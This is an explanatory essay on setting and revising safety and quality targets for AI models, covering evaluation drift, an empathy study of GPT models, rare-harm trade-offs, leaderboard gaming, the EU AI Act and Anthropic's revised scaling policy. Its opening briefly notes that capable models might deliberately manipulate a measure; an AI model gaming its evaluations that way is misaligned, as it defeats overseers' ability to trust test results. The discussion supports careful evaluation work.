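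Adversarial manipulation is harder to plan for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that its findings might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a measure, which the tested models were not expected to be able to do. Results from small models may therefore understate the problem for leading assistants.

### Tests that change under the target

Even if neither the developer nor the model interferes with a measure, the test behind it may not last. OpenAI introduced its difficult prompts because its earlier tests of disallowed content had become "relatively saturated". OpenAI also warns in the GPT-5.6 card that scores from outside the card's table generally aren't directly comparable with those in it, because policies, graders and datasets change.

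OpenAI's earlier results gave GPT-5.1 Thinking a failure rate of 15.9% on difficult prompts about hate, but the GPT-5.6 card gives it a rate of 19.2%. Between the two tests, OpenAI merged the "hate" category with "harassment", and it may also have used a later version of the model. GPT-5.1 Thinking would have met a target of at most 18% on the first test and missed it on the second.

OpenAI's table also shows the best remedy, which is to score older models again on the new test so that the developer can convert its target. Suppose the invented assistant has a limit of 0.10% unsafe responses and its current version measures 0.08%. A new grader marks 0.12% of the same responses as unsafe. Leaving the limit at 0.10% would make the target a third stricter, although nobody decided to tighten it. Raising the limit to 0.15% keeps it equally strict, as long as the new grader's rate is always 1.5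 times the old one's.

But if the extra cases are real, the developer has been tolerating more harm than it thought. It should say so and reconsider the limit instead of treating the conversion as a technicality. It should also save the old responses, since it can regrade them even after retiring the model that wrote them.

### Did newer GPT models lose their empathy?

Users sometimes object to a change that no metric shows. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many said its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations about problems such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. Each model went through each conversation five times, giving ten replies each time, for a total of 2,100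 replies. A model grader scored them from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No (p = 0.115) |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Weighted total of all six | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | No (p = 0.582) |

Empathy hardly changed on this measure, and the small difference favoured the newer models. Safety changed more, improving on one measure and worsening on another. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

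The weighted total doesn't show this trade-off, and GPT-5-mini's small lead depends on the weights. Keeman and Keeman gave crisis recognition 30% of the total and safe advice 20%. If those two weights were swapped, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would both score 9.20. Two clinicians who disagreed about whether missing a crisis is worse than giving unsafe advice could therefore disagree about whether the update was an improvement.

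The study doesn't prove that the protesters were wrong. The grader came from a company that the first author founded, and nobody compared its scores with human experts'. The conversations were scripted, and GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation. The scores were also close to the top of the scale, where it may be hard to distinguish good replies from exceptional ones. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's less predictable replies included occasional moments of unusual insight that people remembered, but they didn't test this. Users may also have meant something the grader didn't score, such as familiarity or a particular tone.

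A developer can respond by splitting a vague complaint into parts and setting a target for each, as this study did. It could also ask users to compare replies from the old and new models without knowing which is which, to test whether they can detect the loss they describe. It may not need a single target for tone, because it can let users choose. It can't leave crisis recognition to user choice, because the person most affected may be in no state to choose well.

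### Harms too rare to weigh

A target for ordinary errors can start from a rough exchange rate, such as 50 right answers for each unsafe response, but the uncertainty about the rarest and worst harms is too large to set even a rough rate.

Suppose a filter halves the chance that the invented assistant helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, but wrongly blocks 50,000 harmless requests a day, or about 18 million a year. The table shows the result under two sets of assumptions about the risk without the filter.

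| Yearly chance of an attack | Deaths if it happens | Deaths avoided per year, on average | False blocks per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 365,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 365 million |

The answers differ by a factor of 1,000, and we won't learn from experience which is closer. Even if the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 100, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without one, so a safe decade would be little evidence for one row over the other.

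The developer may not need an exact ratio, though. It can work out where its decision would change and check whether the plausible estimates all fall on one side. If it would accept a million false blocks to prevent one death, the filter is worthwhile when it prevents more than about 18 deaths a year. Here the estimates run from 0.05 to 50, which is on both sides of that threshold, so the developer still has to decide how cautious to be.

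A developer can still set a target for something measurable, such as the share of realistic test attacks that the filter stops. This is probably the best available approach, but the target is a proxy for how well the filter stops real attacks, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for attacks that the test leaves out.

### The case for fixing targets first

Even with targets this unreliable, a developer takes a risk if it waits for the results and then relies on judgement, because by then the people judging usually want to launch. They have spent months on the candidate and can nearly always find a plausible reason why the measure it failed was the wrong one.

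Honest people can fool themselves in this way. Suppose a team has four defensible definitions of an unsafe response, and a bad candidate has a 20% chance of passing under each. If the four results were independent, the candidate would have a 59% chance of passing at least one. Real definitions overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but still well above 20%.

AI companies have had a similar freedom. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons. Companies could gain an advantage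 even by testing identical or nearly identical versions.

European law requires developers to set targets in advance for some AI systems. Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act (2024), they must test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. High-risk systems include those used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components of certain regulated products. Software sold to calculate children's paracetamol doses could well be high-risk, but a general assistant isn't high-risk merely because a parent might ask it about paracetamol.

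The rule doesn't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act doesn't set the thresholds or forbid developers from changing them later. The same article describes risk management as a continuous process with regular review and updating. Under the Act, developers should therefore commit to a threshold before each test and keep learning between tests. The documentation rules also call for dated and signed test reports, which make it harder to falsely claim that a threshold was set before the test.

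### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-known case of an AI company making a commitment in advance and later changing it. The first version, from 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause for this reason if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

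Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. It also said its thresholds had been harder to apply than expected, because tests couldn't always show clearly whether a model had crossed one.

Critics saw the change as the end of the company's main restraint on itself. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *TIME* that the change was understandable. But he worried that without fixed thresholds to trigger a halt, the danger could build up gradually without any single moment raising the alarm.

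Discovering that nobody can reliably measure a threshold is a good reason to revise it, and Shankar and colleagues' participants discovered much the same thing about their own criteria. Anthropic's other reason, competition, is weaker, because the company already had competitors in 2023 and its promise was valuable mainly as a commitment to resist that pressure. Outsiders can't rely much on a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep. Still, Anthropic may be right that a pause would now do little good, and rewriting the policy openly was better than keeping the old words and interpreting them more and more loosely.

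### Provisional targets

A developer can admit that a target is probably imperfect and still refuse to relax it when a candidate has just failed. To do both, it would set a provisional target with a review date, name the person responsible, record the reasons for the number, and forbid anyone to loosen it during the release it governs.

Suppose a candidate for the invented assistant has an unsafe rate of 0.12% against the limit of 0.10%. The head of product points out that many of the violations are gory passages in horror stories and argues that the policy shouldn't count them. This may be correct, but the candidate still fails under the rule, and the named owner records the argument for the next review. At that review, graders apply the proposed definition to saved responses from several earlier versions, and the owner sets a new limit for later releases.

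The team could exploit a loophole by calling the same candidate a new release the following week. To prevent this, the developer should have someone who hasn't seen the candidate's results set the new limit, and should test the candidate against it on fresh conversations.

If the update would have given 100,000 more right answers a day and the review is 30 days away, the delay deprives users of three million right answers. An early review is sometimes justified for this reason, if it follows the same procedure. The developer should also allow corrections to a broken test. For example, if a grader has a bug, the team should fix it and regrade both versions, regardless of which one benefits.

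Tightening a target during a release is less suspect than loosening it, and testers who discover a new kind of harm should be able to stop a launch. But a stricter safety target can increase refusals, so the limit on over-refusal has to stay in force.

Small changes to a limit can add up over several reviews, as small regressions do over several releases. The owner should therefore compare each proposed limit with both the original and the latest one, and explain the total change from the original.

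These rules help most with criteria drift and changing tests, because they give the developer a set time to use what it has learned. They also make rationalisation harder. They help less with Goodhart's law, because countering it requires measures kept out of training, and they don't show how to weigh a harm that has never happened. None of the studies above compared teams that used such rules with teams that didn't, so the evidence for them is fairly indirect.

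They also affect how a company changes a target more than whether it keeps it. Anthropic published its new policy with a date and its reasons, but it still dropped the promise to pause. An internal owner is probably enough for an ordinary limit on over-refusal, but where the public depends on a commitment, someone outside the company should have to agree before the company can weaken it.
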